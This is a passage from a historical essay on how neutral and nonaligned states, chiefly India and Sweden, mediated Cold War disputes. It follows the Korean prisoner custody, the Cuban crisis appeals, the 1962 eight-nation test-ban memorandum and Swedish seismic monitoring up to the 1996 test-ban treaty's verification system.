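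Barnes seems to overstate the Indian resolution's importance in calling it "the essential means" of ending the war. Stalin's death explains the timing better than anything done at the UN, and two governments that wanted an armistice could probably have devised some form of neutral custody themselves. The resolution's clearest effect was on the United States. Because 54 states had voted for one set of terms, American allies could hold the United States to those terms in May, when it tried to offer harsher ones. Another article by Barnes, *Between the blocs*, describes India's role at such moments as constraining, which fits the evidence better.

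### Guarding the prisoners

The new Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission had an Indian chairman, Lieutenant General K. S. Thimayya, and only India could supply its troops, sending about 6,000. Rhee refused to allow them on South Korean soil, so helicopters carried them from ships off Inchon to the demilitarised zone. By late September they were guarding 22,604 men from the UN Command's camps, 14,704 of them Chinese and 7,900 North Korean. In a smaller camp they held 359 prisoners who had refused to leave the Communist side: 335 South Koreans, 23 Americans and one Briton.

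According to the commission's own account in the United Nations' *The Korean Question* (1954), this force never had more than 2,818 riflemen to guard a southern camp of fifty-five compounds. If the men had every other night off, ordinary guard duty took all but 124 of them.

Each side had ninety days to talk to its captured men in sessions that the terms called "explanations." Each prisoner went into a tent, where officials from home told him about his right to return, and he said what he wanted. Many prisoners in the southern camp arrived quietly and then shouted slogans until the guards took them out. The Indians had to keep three unarmed soldiers in each tent.

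On 16 October two compounds of North Koreans refused to come out. The Indian commander estimated that forcing them would cause 300 to 400 casualties. Poland and Czechoslovakia said he already had his orders. Sweden and Switzerland opposed using force, and the Swiss member warned that his government might leave the commission. India thought the terms permitted force, but it would not risk a massacre unless all five members shared the responsibility. It called off the operation and relied on persuasion from then on.

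The Chinese and North Korean officials repeatedly asked for prisoners who would not come, then demanded that men already interviewed be kept in separate compounds from those still waiting. They used only ten of their ninety days. The UN Command's report, also published as the United Nations' *The Korean Question* (1954), blames them for turning down groups that were willing to attend. The commission's majority put more of the blame on the prisoners' leaders, and both explanations are partly true.

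| | From UN Command camps | From Chinese and North Korean camps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handed to the commission | 22,604 | 359 |
| Interviewed by 24 December 1953 | 3,190 | 255 |
| Chose to go home after an interview, by that date | 137 | 0 |
| Went home without an interview, by that date | 232 | 8 |
| Passed to the former captors, or to Red Cross societies on their side, in January 1954 | 21,805 | 347 |
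| Taken to India in February 1954 | 86 | 2 |

The commission was meant to ensure that prisoners chose freely whether to go home, but its members could not agree on whether they had. India, Poland and Czechoslovakia found that an organisation inside the southern camp beat or threatened men who wanted to go home. The Indians had intercepted letters suggesting that the organisation had a headquarters in Seoul under South Korea's military police, and they listed nine prisoners as suspected murder victims. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign the report. They argued that the 638 prisoners who eventually left showed that there had been opportunities to leave.

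The best evidence of how far intimidation explained the refusals to go home came by accident. On 31 December Indian soldiers brought the Chinese prisoners of one enclosure out of their tents to check them against a list, and 131 asked to go home. That was almost as many as in three months of interviews, so some men had certainly wanted to leave and had not dared. But the 131 were only 3 percent of the enclosure's roughly 4,400 prisoners, compared with about 4 percent of those interviewed. If every prisoner from the UN Command's camps had been interviewed and had chosen to go home at the same rate as those who were, between 900 and 1,000 would have gone. Intimidation could have kept the rate down even during the list check, as the majority believed, but it must have been very effective if it explained most of the refusals.

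The political conference never met, so India had the deciding vote on what to do next. India sided with Sweden and Switzerland to end the explanations on 23 December, and with Poland and Czechoslovakia to declare that the prisoners could not yet become civilians. Thimayya told both commands that he could neither keep the prisoners nor free them, and on 20 January he began returning them to their former captors. Both commands protested, the UN Command because he had not released the prisoners himself, and the Chinese and North Koreans because he had not kept them. On 23 January the UN Command freed the prisoners returned to it, and the Chinese among them went to Taiwan.

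The commission was left with 88 men who wanted to go to neutral countries, and India's troops took them along when they returned to India. The Indian government told Parliament in March 1954 that some of the men had threatened suicide if the soldiers left without them. Resettling them took years. According to *Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission*, a history on a website about Korean medals, 55 eventually went to Brazil, 14 to Argentina and 8 back to their homelands, while 11 stayed in India.

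For nearly all the prisoners, Indian custody changed little except the date of their release. Its value was that it let China sign the armistice without conceding that its soldiers might refuse to return, and let the United States sign without forcing them to. India was also hard to replace. The UN Command had suggested Switzerland and then Pakistan as sole custodian, but few countries could send thousands of soldiers abroad and were also acceptable to Washington, Beijing and Moscow. Eisenhower's negotiators had started out far from India's plan, but he sent Nehru a message of thanks in February 1954.

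### A commission with no casting vote

The armistice also set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side built up its forces. Each side could replace worn-out weapons and departing troops one for one, through five named ports of entry. Any state that had sent no combat troops to Korea counted as neutral. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side chose two Soviet allies, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

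The commission had no Indian chair, and its inspection teams were split as evenly as the commission itself. When the Swedes and Swiss wanted to look beyond the ports in North Korea, the Poles and Czechoslovaks could block them, and a dispute over an alleged violation could end in a two-to-two tie. In the South, the Americans complained that the teams inspected their ports thoroughly while the North rearmed out of sight, and Rhee's government treated the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as spies.

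In June 1956 the UN Command made the inspection teams in the South withdraw to the demilitarised zone, and inspections in the North ended as well. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new kinds of weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in 1958.

An Indian chair could have broken the ties on the Supervisory Commission, but it is less clear that this would have saved the inspections, because the host government could still have kept inspectors out of a railway yard after a majority voted to inspect it. India chaired a similar commission in Indochina from 1954, with Canada and Poland, and governments there obstructed its inspectors too. The Repatriation Commission had an odd number of members and still could not get two compounds of prisoners to come out. It could, however, reach decisions. It ended the explanations over the objections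 of two members and refused to declare the prisoners civilians over the objections of the other two, whereas either pair could block a decision on the Supervisory Commission.

The Supervisory Commission survived as a small presence at Panmunjom, the truce village. North Korea forced out the Czech officers in 1993 and the Poles in 1995 because it no longer saw them as its own nominees after both countries had left the Soviet bloc. Swedish officers were still there when Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

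### The Belgrade appeals

When the Belgrade conference met in September 1961, East Germany had just built the Berlin Wall and the superpowers seemed close to war over the city. The conference sent letters urging Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate directly. Nehru and President Nkrumah of Ghana delivered one in Moscow, and Presidents Sukarno of Indonesia and Keïta of Mali took the other to Washington.

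Both leaders politely replied that they were willing to talk. Their foreign ministers did begin discussing Berlin in New York later that month, but Kennedy had been preparing for negotiations since August. Khrushchev began a private correspondence with Kennedy at the end of September, and no nonaligned government had a part in it. The appeal perhaps made it slightly easier for each man to look reasonable. Unlike Menon's resolution, it contained no terms that either of them could use, and the conference had nothing like the Indian force to offer.

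### Cuba, October 1962

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island. Representatives of more than forty states, most of them nonaligned, met at the United Nations and pressed the acting secretary-general, U Thant of Burma, to step in. On 24 October Thant asked Khrushchev to suspend arms shipments and Kennedy to suspend the blockade for two or three weeks while they talked.

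The next day, Khrushchev accepted Thant's appeal for a pause. Kennedy did not, because a pause would have left the missiles in place. But he worried about a clash at sea, and his officials asked Thant to send a second, narrower appeal. Thant asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the blockade for a short time and Kennedy to avoid a confrontation with them. Both agreed, each on condition that the other complied.

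This is better evidence of usefulness than exists for most neutral diplomacy, because one rival asked for the help and the other acted on it. The effect was still modest, since most of the Soviet ships carrying weapons had stopped or turned round before Khrushchev received even the first appeal. Thant gave him a way to keep them back at the request of the United Nations instead of under American orders. The nonaligned states had helped prompt Thant to act, and he told both leaders that he was writing on behalf of many governments, but Washington asked him directly for the second appeal.

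Brazil tried to reach Cuba, the third government involved. Brazil was an American ally by treaty and had only sent an observer to the Belgrade conference, but it had kept its embassy in Havana after the United States closed its own. On 27 October Kennedy's advisers approved a message to Fidel Castro, which Brazil would present as its own idea, suggesting that Cuba's relations with its neighbours, including the United States, could improve a great deal if the missiles were removed. President João Goulart sent a general to Havana to deliver it. He arrived on 29 October, a day after Khrushchev, without consulting Castro, had agreed to withdraw the missiles. Switzerland, which looked after American interests in Cuba, also carried messages to Havana.

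Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis through direct channels. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 26 October, offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. On the evening of 27 October the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would also go within a few months, provided that Moscow kept this part secret. A public body would have been a poor place to make that promise. Kennedy did consider using Thant as a last resort. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, prepared a statement in which Thant would propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, but it was not needed once Khrushchev accepted the deal.

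The United Nations was supposed to verify the missiles' removal. Thant flew to Havana on 30 October to arrange inspections, but Castro, angry that the deal had been made without consulting him, refused to let inspectors in. American aircraft and warships monitored the removal instead, and Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on their decks so that the Americans could count them. The rivals found this substitute for neutral inspectors within days, and it worked because the missiles were large and had to leave by sea.

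### What the war with China cost India

India played little part in the Cuban crisis because it was at war with China. Chinese troops attacked along the Himalayan border on 20 October 1962, two days before Kennedy's announcement, and quickly routed the Indian army. Nehru asked the United States and Britain for weapons, and in November asked Washington for air support. China declared a ceasefire on 21 November.

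Neither side in Korea had ever fully trusted India. In 1953 the United States kept it out of the planned political conference, although Indian soldiers were about to take charge of the prisoners whose future the conference was meant to decide. Beijing used India to speak for it at the United Nations, where the Nationalists held China's seat, but *'China Marching with India'*, a study based partly on Chinese sources, finds that the two governments had competing ideas of how newly independent states should fit into the international system. Both sides could still work with India because they needed a particular job done and could watch India do it.

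The border war undermined the special advantage India had during the Korean War, when it could talk to Beijing and Washington could not. India now needed a go-between itself, and six nonaligned states, led by Ceylon, met in Colombo that December to offer mediation. India accepted their proposals, China attached reservations, and the two never opened talks on that basis. Most of the nonaligned governments had also declined to take India's side. The war did much less harm to India's position with Washington and Moscow, and India kept its seat in the test-ban talks at Geneva, to which China was not a party.

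## The eight nonaligned states and the nuclear test ban, 1962–63

The test-ban talks in Geneva gave India another chance to draft terms for two hostile sides, this time with seven other governments. In April 1962 the eight proposed a way to police a ban on underground nuclear explosions, the question that had stopped the talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all accepted the proposal as a basis for negotiation, but the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground explosions.

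### Earthquakes and inspectors

Other countries can collect the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground explosion may leave them only a tremor to study. Around 1960, seismologists often could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and designed a worldwide monitoring network of 160 to 170 manned stations on land and ten on ships. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US government's disarmament agency, reports that the experts expected 20 to 100 underground events of about five kilotons to remain unexplained each year. American tests in Nevada in autumn 1958 produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and the American estimate of unexplained events rose to 1,500 a year, or 300 with better equipment.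 Soviet scientists replied that the Americans had used inferior instruments and had apparently misrepresented their findings.

Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by searching the site for radioactive debris, as the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* explains. The Western governments wanted the right to make such visits on Soviet soil. Moscow agreed for a time and in July 1960 offered three a year, while the West wanted twenty.

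In 1961 the Soviet position hardened. Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that he would never accept a single neutral administrator for the control system, because "there are no neutral men". By June his government was suggesting that inspection without general disarmament would amount to espionage. On 1 September the Soviet Union resumed testing, ending a pause that both sides had kept since late 1958. In November it proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with each side using its own instruments to check compliance. Underground tests would also stop, but controls over them would have to wait for a general disarmament agreement.

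The Western governments would not accept a halt to underground tests on trust. In the *Joint Statement With the United Kingdom on Nuclear Testing* of 10 April 1962 (American Presidency Project), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called verification inside the Soviet Union "a point of cardinal importance".

### A committee of eighteen

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee first met in Geneva on 14 March 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on its membership, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed it. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had five seats each, although France never took its seat. The other eight went to Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, which by then was Egypt alone. Delegates called all eight "non-aligned", but Sweden was neutral, and Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United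 States.

The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairmen and sat with the British on a three-member subcommittee that handled the test ban. The eight could circulate proposals and speak about testing in the full committee, but they had no seat on the subcommittee, where the nuclear powers would bargain over the details.

### What the eight proposed

The eight submitted their joint memorandum on 16 April. Its text, which is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962), has only six paragraphs. The first two and the last appeal to the nuclear powers to keep negotiating. The plan is in the other three:

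- **Paragraph 3, detection posts.** The parties could set up a system of continuous observation "on a purely scientific and non-political basis". They could build it on existing national networks, or on selected posts from those networks, and add new posts by agreement if necessary. Better instruments would improve it.
- **Paragraph 4, the commission.** The parties might create an international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly" from nonaligned countries, with a staff. It would process all the data and report any nuclear explosion or suspicious event. Every party would accept an obligation to give it the facts it needed to establish what a suspicious event was. "Pursuant to this obligation", the parties "could invite" the commission to visit the site.
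- **Paragraph 5, doubtful cases.** If the commission could not identify an event, it would tell the government concerned what needed urgent clarification. The two would consult about further measures, including a visit, and the government would give "speedy and full co-operation". The commission would then report its assessment to all the parties, who would be free to decide what to do about the treaty.

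The plan took national detection posts from the Soviet position and an international body from the Western one. On inspections, the eight wrote of an obligation in one sentence and an invitation in the next, without saying whether a government could refuse a visit.

### One text, two readings

Moscow answered within three days. It said it was willing to study the proposals as a basis for further negotiations, and that they shattered the Western "myth" that a ban needed an extensive international control system. It also asked the nuclear powers to stop testing while the talks continued, just before the United States began a series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific. Accepting the memorandum therefore had obvious propaganda value for Moscow. The United States and Britain accepted it as "one of the bases" for negotiation.

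The three governments soon disagreed about what they had accepted. Semyon Tsarapkin set out the Soviet view in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament on 3 May (*Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting*, 1962). Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate, gave his fullest reply there on 29 May (*Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting*, 1962).

| | Soviet reading | American reading |
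| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection posts | National stations under national control | One agreed system, with new stations where there were gaps, some of them perhaps international |
| Commission | Studies the data that governments send it | Also helps run the system and decides when a visit is necessary |
| Visits | The government concerned decides each time | The government must invite the commission when it considers a visit essential |

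Tsarapkin had the better case on visits, since "could invite" is an unusual way to express a duty, but Dean's was stronger on the posts. The eight states had written of a single system and of new stations, whereas by Dean's account Tsarapkin would add stations only to national networks and refused to let technical questions of spacing decide where they went.

Dean acknowledged one large difference from earlier Western plans. Those had given each nuclear side the right to demand an inspection of the other, but under the memorandum the commission would decide when to ask for one. Still, the United States, like the Soviet Union, was not ready to leave the judgement to neutral scientists alone. On 3 May Dean had said that the commission's scientists should probably represent their governments, and that they should not all come from nonaligned countries.

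Valerian Zorin, the head of the Soviet delegation, clarified his government's position a little on 9 May. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Thirteenth Meeting* (1962), the British delegate, Sir Michael Wright, quoted him two days later as saying that in individual cases it would be possible to invite members of the commission to inspect an event on the spot, but "it is we who will do this". Wright could not tell from the interpreter's English whether Moscow meant that it might invite the commission or that it would. He suggested agreeing only on the principle of inspection and moving on to the posts and the commission. Tsarapkin replied that the West first had to accept the memorandum's principles as they stood.

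The American delegation described its tactics on 16 May in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. For four weeks it had addressed its test ban statements mainly to the memorandum, while taking care not to give up any part of the American position. It had presented these statements as "mere tentative explorations" and had drawn up a long list of details to discuss. It had thus responded to the Soviet acceptance by "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". Turning the dispute into one about interpretation had also kept the sponsors out of it, because they did not want to take sides between East and West. The delegation worried most that Moscow might produce a draft treaty based on the memorandum. It advised Washington to make any new proposal look "at least superficially" related to the eight-nation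 plan.

The sponsors could see that the nuclear powers were using the memorandum to help maintain their original positions, and Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico said on 9 May that they should not. But the eight would not interpret the text for the three powers, and asked them to negotiate instead of arguing over it. Brazil's delegate later complained of a "courtroom debate" and said that the eight would accept any interpretation the nuclear powers agreed on, if it ended all tests. The eight's refusal to interpret the memorandum kept it acceptable to both sides, but also allowed them to go on accepting it without making concessions.

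Menon's resolution on the Korean prisoners had also included two conflicting principles, but it specified who would hold the prisoners and when each step would happen. The eight states left far more for the parties to settle. Dean pointed out that they had not dealt with the commission's size, voting rules or who would pay for it.

### Whether a refusal would break the treaty

The quarrel over invitations was about a real problem, because a government that was testing secretly would be the least likely to invite inspectors. On 20 August Wright reminded the full committee of Tsarapkin's 1959 statement that a state conducting secret tests would "never allow any inspection team to enter its territory".

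In October, Arthur Lall of India gave the sponsors' best answer in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1246th Meeting* (1962). He said the commission, not the suspected government, would decide whether an event was suspicious and whether a visit was necessary. If the government did not cooperate, the other parties could then act as they saw fit.

The consequences of refusing the commission's request depended on a point Wright had raised, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventy-Second Meeting* (1962). If refusal counted as a breach of the treaty, it would release the other parties from their obligations, and inspection by invitation would be almost as good as inspection by right. If it did not, the other parties would have to decide whether to abandon the treaty without proof that anyone had broken it. The eight could have settled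 this in a sentence, but they might have lost Moscow's acceptance by doing so.

Scientists and public figures from both blocs tried to fill the gap at a Pugwash conference in Cambridge, England, that summer. They suggested either adding one compulsory inspection a year in each country or trying the plan without compulsory inspections for two years. Lall took this as proof that the memorandum presented no problem of interpretation. The suggestions seem more like proof of such a problem, since they differed on the point in dispute.

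### The number of inspections

The West lowered its demands in the summer of 1962. American research on detecting underground explosions had produced better seismic data, and on 1 August Kennedy announced that fewer inspections would be enough. Wright gave the details on 20 August. In 1961 the West had wanted nineteen posts in the Soviet Union run by 380 foreigners, but it would now let Soviet citizens run them. It had already reduced its demand from twenty inspections a year to between twelve and twenty, and was now willing to discuss fewer. The inspectors could travel in a Soviet aircraft with a Soviet pilot and as many Soviet observers as Moscow wanted.

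A week later the United States and Britain offered a choice between a treaty banning all tests, with required inspections, and one banning all but underground tests, with no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both and proposed combining the partial ban with an unverified halt to underground tests.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the General Assembly tried to press both sides on 6 November with a resolution calling for all tests to stop by 1 January 1963. If the nuclear powers could not agree on a full treaty by then, they should ban all except underground tests and suspend those, with an international scientific commission to provide assurance. The United States and Britain voted against the deadline, and the Soviet bloc voted against the interim plan. The resolution passed 75 to 0, with 21 abstentions.

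By then the two sides had begun discussing numbers privately. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator, evidently Dean, recalled that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, had asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three detection stations and two or three "invitational" inspections on Soviet territory.

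On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that a number close to that would be enough, which Dean denied. Kennedy replied on 28 December that he hoped the suggestions would start them "down the road to an agreement" (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). But he also said that eight or ten inspections were required, according to a press report from the time on Realtime1960s.

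The gap kept shrinking, and by March 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In April the American and British ambassadors took a new offer to Khrushchev. A newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put it at thirty inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. If the report was right, the two sides were little more than one inspection a year apart.

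The difference between three and seven inspections could matter to a government worried about cheating. Suppose instruments left seventy events a year on Soviet territory unexplained, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits about 42 percent. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first, which would raise both chances. Even the smaller risk might deter a state from testing secretly.

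Khrushchev thought he had offered what the Americans wanted, while the Americans had already come down from twenty inspections, so each side could feel that the other owed the next concession. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Dean had seen no point in discussing numbers until Moscow accepted the principle of objective inspection. In the spring of 1963, a Czechoslovak delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that agreeing on a quota would make it possible to solve everything else. Neither side moved far enough, and the bargaining failed.

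### Three powers in Moscow

In early July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and he no longer insisted that those tests stop as well. Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain went to Moscow to negotiate with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. According to the communiqué on the American Presidency Project's site, they initialled the text on 25 July. The three countries' foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

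The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the country that sets them off. It has no commission, network of monitoring posts or inspections, because each side trusted its own instruments to detect prohibited tests.

None of the eight took part in the Moscow talks. They had wanted a complete ban, and some had doubted that a partial one would work. James Barrington of Burma had warned in October 1962, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962), that if one party kept developing weapons underground, another that could not afford the extra cost would be unlikely to stand by. He thought a partial ban that collapsed could do more harm than no ban. All eight signed the treaty anyway. The ban has lasted, but he was right that it would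 not stop weapons development, because the superpowers moved their tests underground.

### Influence, cover or neither

The sponsors believed they had moved both sides. Barrington admitted that the nuclear powers had not used the memorandum quite as its sponsors intended, but said that it had "certainly unfrozen the situation". There is some evidence for this. In November 1961 Moscow had proposed a ban with no international commission and no inspection, but by May 1962 it accepted a commission and the possibility of visits. The West gave up its demand for foreign staff at the detection posts. The American ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, thanked all eight states by name for bringing the two positions closer.

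Each piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Dean argued that Moscow gave up nothing by accepting a commission that sat outside the Soviet Union and had no power inside it. If so, accepting one was close to the cheap talk that Kydd warns against in his models. Stevenson, in the same speech, attributed the Western concessions to better seismic techniques. Lall also counted the Western offer of August 1962, a ban on above-ground tests that required no inspection, as a measure of progress. But Clemens and Griffiths show that the West had made much the same offer in September 1961, and had first proposed a ban limited to some environments in April 1959.

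For the United States, the documents fit better with the view that the memorandum was cover. The cable of 16 May is the strongest evidence because the delegation was writing to its own government and had no reason to flatter the eight. It shows the Americans using the memorandum to avoid concessions in May. When they made concessions in August, they had new data to justify them, and Wright presented the package as a way across the "bridge" that the eight had provided, which was close to what the cable had recommended.

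The Soviet side is harder to judge because the evidence comes mostly from public statements and Western records. Clemens and Griffiths think that Moscow paid the memorandum "lip service". Kuznetsov's question in October suggests slightly more. He asked it in private, with no audience to impress, and he had in mind inspections by invitation. Their number was close to the three that Moscow had offered in 1960 and then withdrawn. The memorandum may therefore have let Khrushchev return to an old offer without appearing to give in to the West, much as U Thant's appeal let him hold back his ships that same month. The Cuban crisis could also have brought him back to that offer without the eight.

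The memorandum made little or no difference to the treaty. It was meant to make an underground ban verifiable, but the three powers reached agreement by leaving underground tests out. They negotiated this partial ban, an idea older than the committee, through private letters and direct talks. At most, the eight gave the subcommittee something new to discuss. By Dean's account, its first eight meetings had repeated the previous year's arguments, and almost everything after that was about the memorandum. That may have helped to keep the talks going, but the three governments had their own reasons to continue.

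Others could also have drafted a compromise. Macmillan had suggested an annual quota of inspections in 1959, and Khrushchev had endorsed it, although Britain was a nuclear power and a member of NATO. The scientists at Cambridge produced two versions in a single conference. Unlike Britain, the eight were outside NATO, which let Moscow accept their plan and use it against the West in the same statement.

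The eight could not settle the technical question behind the dispute, which was whether underground tests could be identified from a distance. Moscow maintained that its instruments could do this but would not show the evidence, and the Americans said that nobody could do it reliably. Ceylon's delegate, who supported the memorandum, told the UN General Assembly that many countries, including his own, did not know enough to judge the science, and that the powers with the knowledge had not released all the data. Of the eight, Sweden later did the most to change that, by recording and analysing the tremors itself.

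## Sweden's seismologists and the monitoring of nuclear tests

In 1965 Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, proposed that countries pool their seismic records of suspected nuclear tests, an idea that became known as the "detection club". A country with only its own instruments largely had to rely on a superpower's account of a distant tremor, but pooled records would let its scientists judge for themselves.

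Sweden could contribute because its defence research institute already followed foreign nuclear tests closely. The institute had also studied how Sweden might build nuclear weapons, an option the government gave up in the late 1960s. In 1969 the institute opened a seismic station on granite about ten kilometres north of the town of Hagfors, far from any industry. Sweden built the station for research and to share data with other countries, according to *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, a presentation from the CTBTO, the test-ban organisation in Vienna. Myrdal, by then minister for disarmament, said at the inauguration, "The globe is very small thanks to the seismological instruments."

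Sweden also founded the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1966, after an inquiry that Myrdal led. For a 1969 study, SIPRI brought together seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console reports in *The GSE Story* (2025) that they thought explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and those of one to ten kilotons in most regions. Explosions below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them in a large cavity. The seismologists estimated that 50 to 100 good stations could monitor the world, far fewer than the experts of 1958 had wanted.

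### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes and explosions both send out several kinds of wave. The P wave is the fastest and squeezes and stretches the rock along its path. The S wave is slower and shakes the rock from side to side. Surface waves are slower still and travel through the outer layers of the earth, with many seconds between crests.

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction within a fraction of a second, which produces a strong P wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a stretch of fault that is often several kilometres long. This usually produces much larger surface waves than an explosion with the same P wave. To tell the two apart, seismologists compare the magnitudes they calculate from each kind of wave. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill.

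The comparison fails for small events, whose surface waves disappear in the background noise. Researchers at the Swedish defence institute described a partial remedy in *Seismic event identification by negative evidence*. They treated a missing surface wave as evidence of an explosion, since an earthquake with the same P wave would probably have produced a visible surface wave. For North American events recorded at Hagfors, this let them apply the comparison to events about half a magnitude smaller, with waves about a third as high.

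Seismologists can also make faint signals clearer with an array, a group of seismometers spread over an area. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so a computer shifts the recordings to line up the wave, then adds them. With 25 instruments, the signal grows 25 times but random noise grows only about √25 = 5 times, so the signal stands out up to five times better. The delays between instruments also show which direction the wave came from, and the time between the arrivals of fast and slow waves gives the distance. For an event 1,000 kilometres away, a P wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second arrives about 160 seconds before a slower wave travelling at 3.5.

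A single array can still locate an explosion badly. In September 1979 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that Norway's large array, 2,200 kilometres away, detected it automatically. But the computer placed it nearly 500 kilometres from the mine, and an analyst left it out of the published bulletin because the signal was poor. Apparently nobody outside the Soviet Union knew about the explosion until the newspaper Izvestiya reported it in 1992. Records from several closer stations would have given a much better location, which was the practical argument for Myrdal's club.

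### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists from both blocs met occasionally in Geneva between 1958 and 1973. After the meeting of July 1973, two young researchers at the Swedish defence institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one in the spring of 1976, and on 22 July the disarmament conference in Geneva, a successor to the eighteen-nation committee, set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

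The group elected Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman and Frode Ringdal of Norway as scientific secretary. Ericsson served until he died in 1982. In February 1983, when East–West relations were bad, the members unanimously chose Dahlman to succeed him. Dahlman remained chairman until the group finished its work in 1996, and Ringdal was secretary for the whole twenty years.

According to Console, a member of the group, Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country at the first session. The Soviet Union and its other allies had joined by the fourth, in the summer of 1977. The group's narrow task was to specify a network of stations, a way to send their data, and centres to process them, without deciding whether a test ban was a good idea or whether anyone had tested in secret. Experts wrote technical papers, alone or with colleagues from other countries, and Ringdal combined them into reports that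 the whole group could accept.

The group's narrow task helped its scientists keep meeting after the political talks collapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete test ban, but President Carter broke off the talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and President Reagan did not resume them.

Politics still affected their work, though. The group's first report, in 1978, distinguished short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and size, from full recordings of the ground's movement. Stations could send the summaries by telex. Full recordings took up far more capacity and gave other countries' scientists much more information, and the Soviet Union and its allies were cautious about exchanging them. For many years Soviet experts also stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva. The Soviet position changed in July 1986, when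 the Soviet ambassador called for much greater use of full recordings. Ringdal and colleagues attribute the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. A Swedish chairman had kept the group together for ten years but had been unable to persuade Moscow to agree to this.

### Three trial networks

The group tested its designs by running them, mostly on ordinary earthquakes.

| Trial | Stations | Data sent | Data centres |
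| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 1984 | 75, in 37 countries | Summary readings, over the world weather network | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| April to June 1991 | 60, in 34 countries | Summary readings and sections of full recordings | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra, Arlington |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Continuous recordings from primary stations, further recordings on request from auxiliary ones | Arlington |

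The 1984 trial showed that stations in both blocs could report to common centres, although the equipment and procedures were too varied for reliable monitoring. In 1991 the four centres could use full recordings to correct and refine their estimates. But they had to compare results and take turns issuing a merged list of events, which persuaded the group that a real system should have only one centre.

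The third trial became the working prototype of that system and depended heavily on American money. The Arlington centre had about fifty full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, and the United States also paid for many of the communication links. Scientists from other countries also worked at the centre. By the end, its reviewed bulletins had listed 99,212 events. When the centre closed, the United States gave its software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

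### The monitoring system of the 1996 treaty

Governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva in January 1994, having agreed beforehand to draw on the group's work. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Its monitoring system has 321 stations:

- 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously
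- 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data when the centre asks for them
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material
- 60 infrasound stations, which listen for very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the oceans

Another 16 laboratories analyse radioactive samples. The negotiators took the primary seismic stations largely from those in the third trial, and they made only slight changes to the auxiliary network that the group had proposed. They had much less shared experience with the other techniques, because few countries had worked on them and nobody had run international trials on a similar scale.

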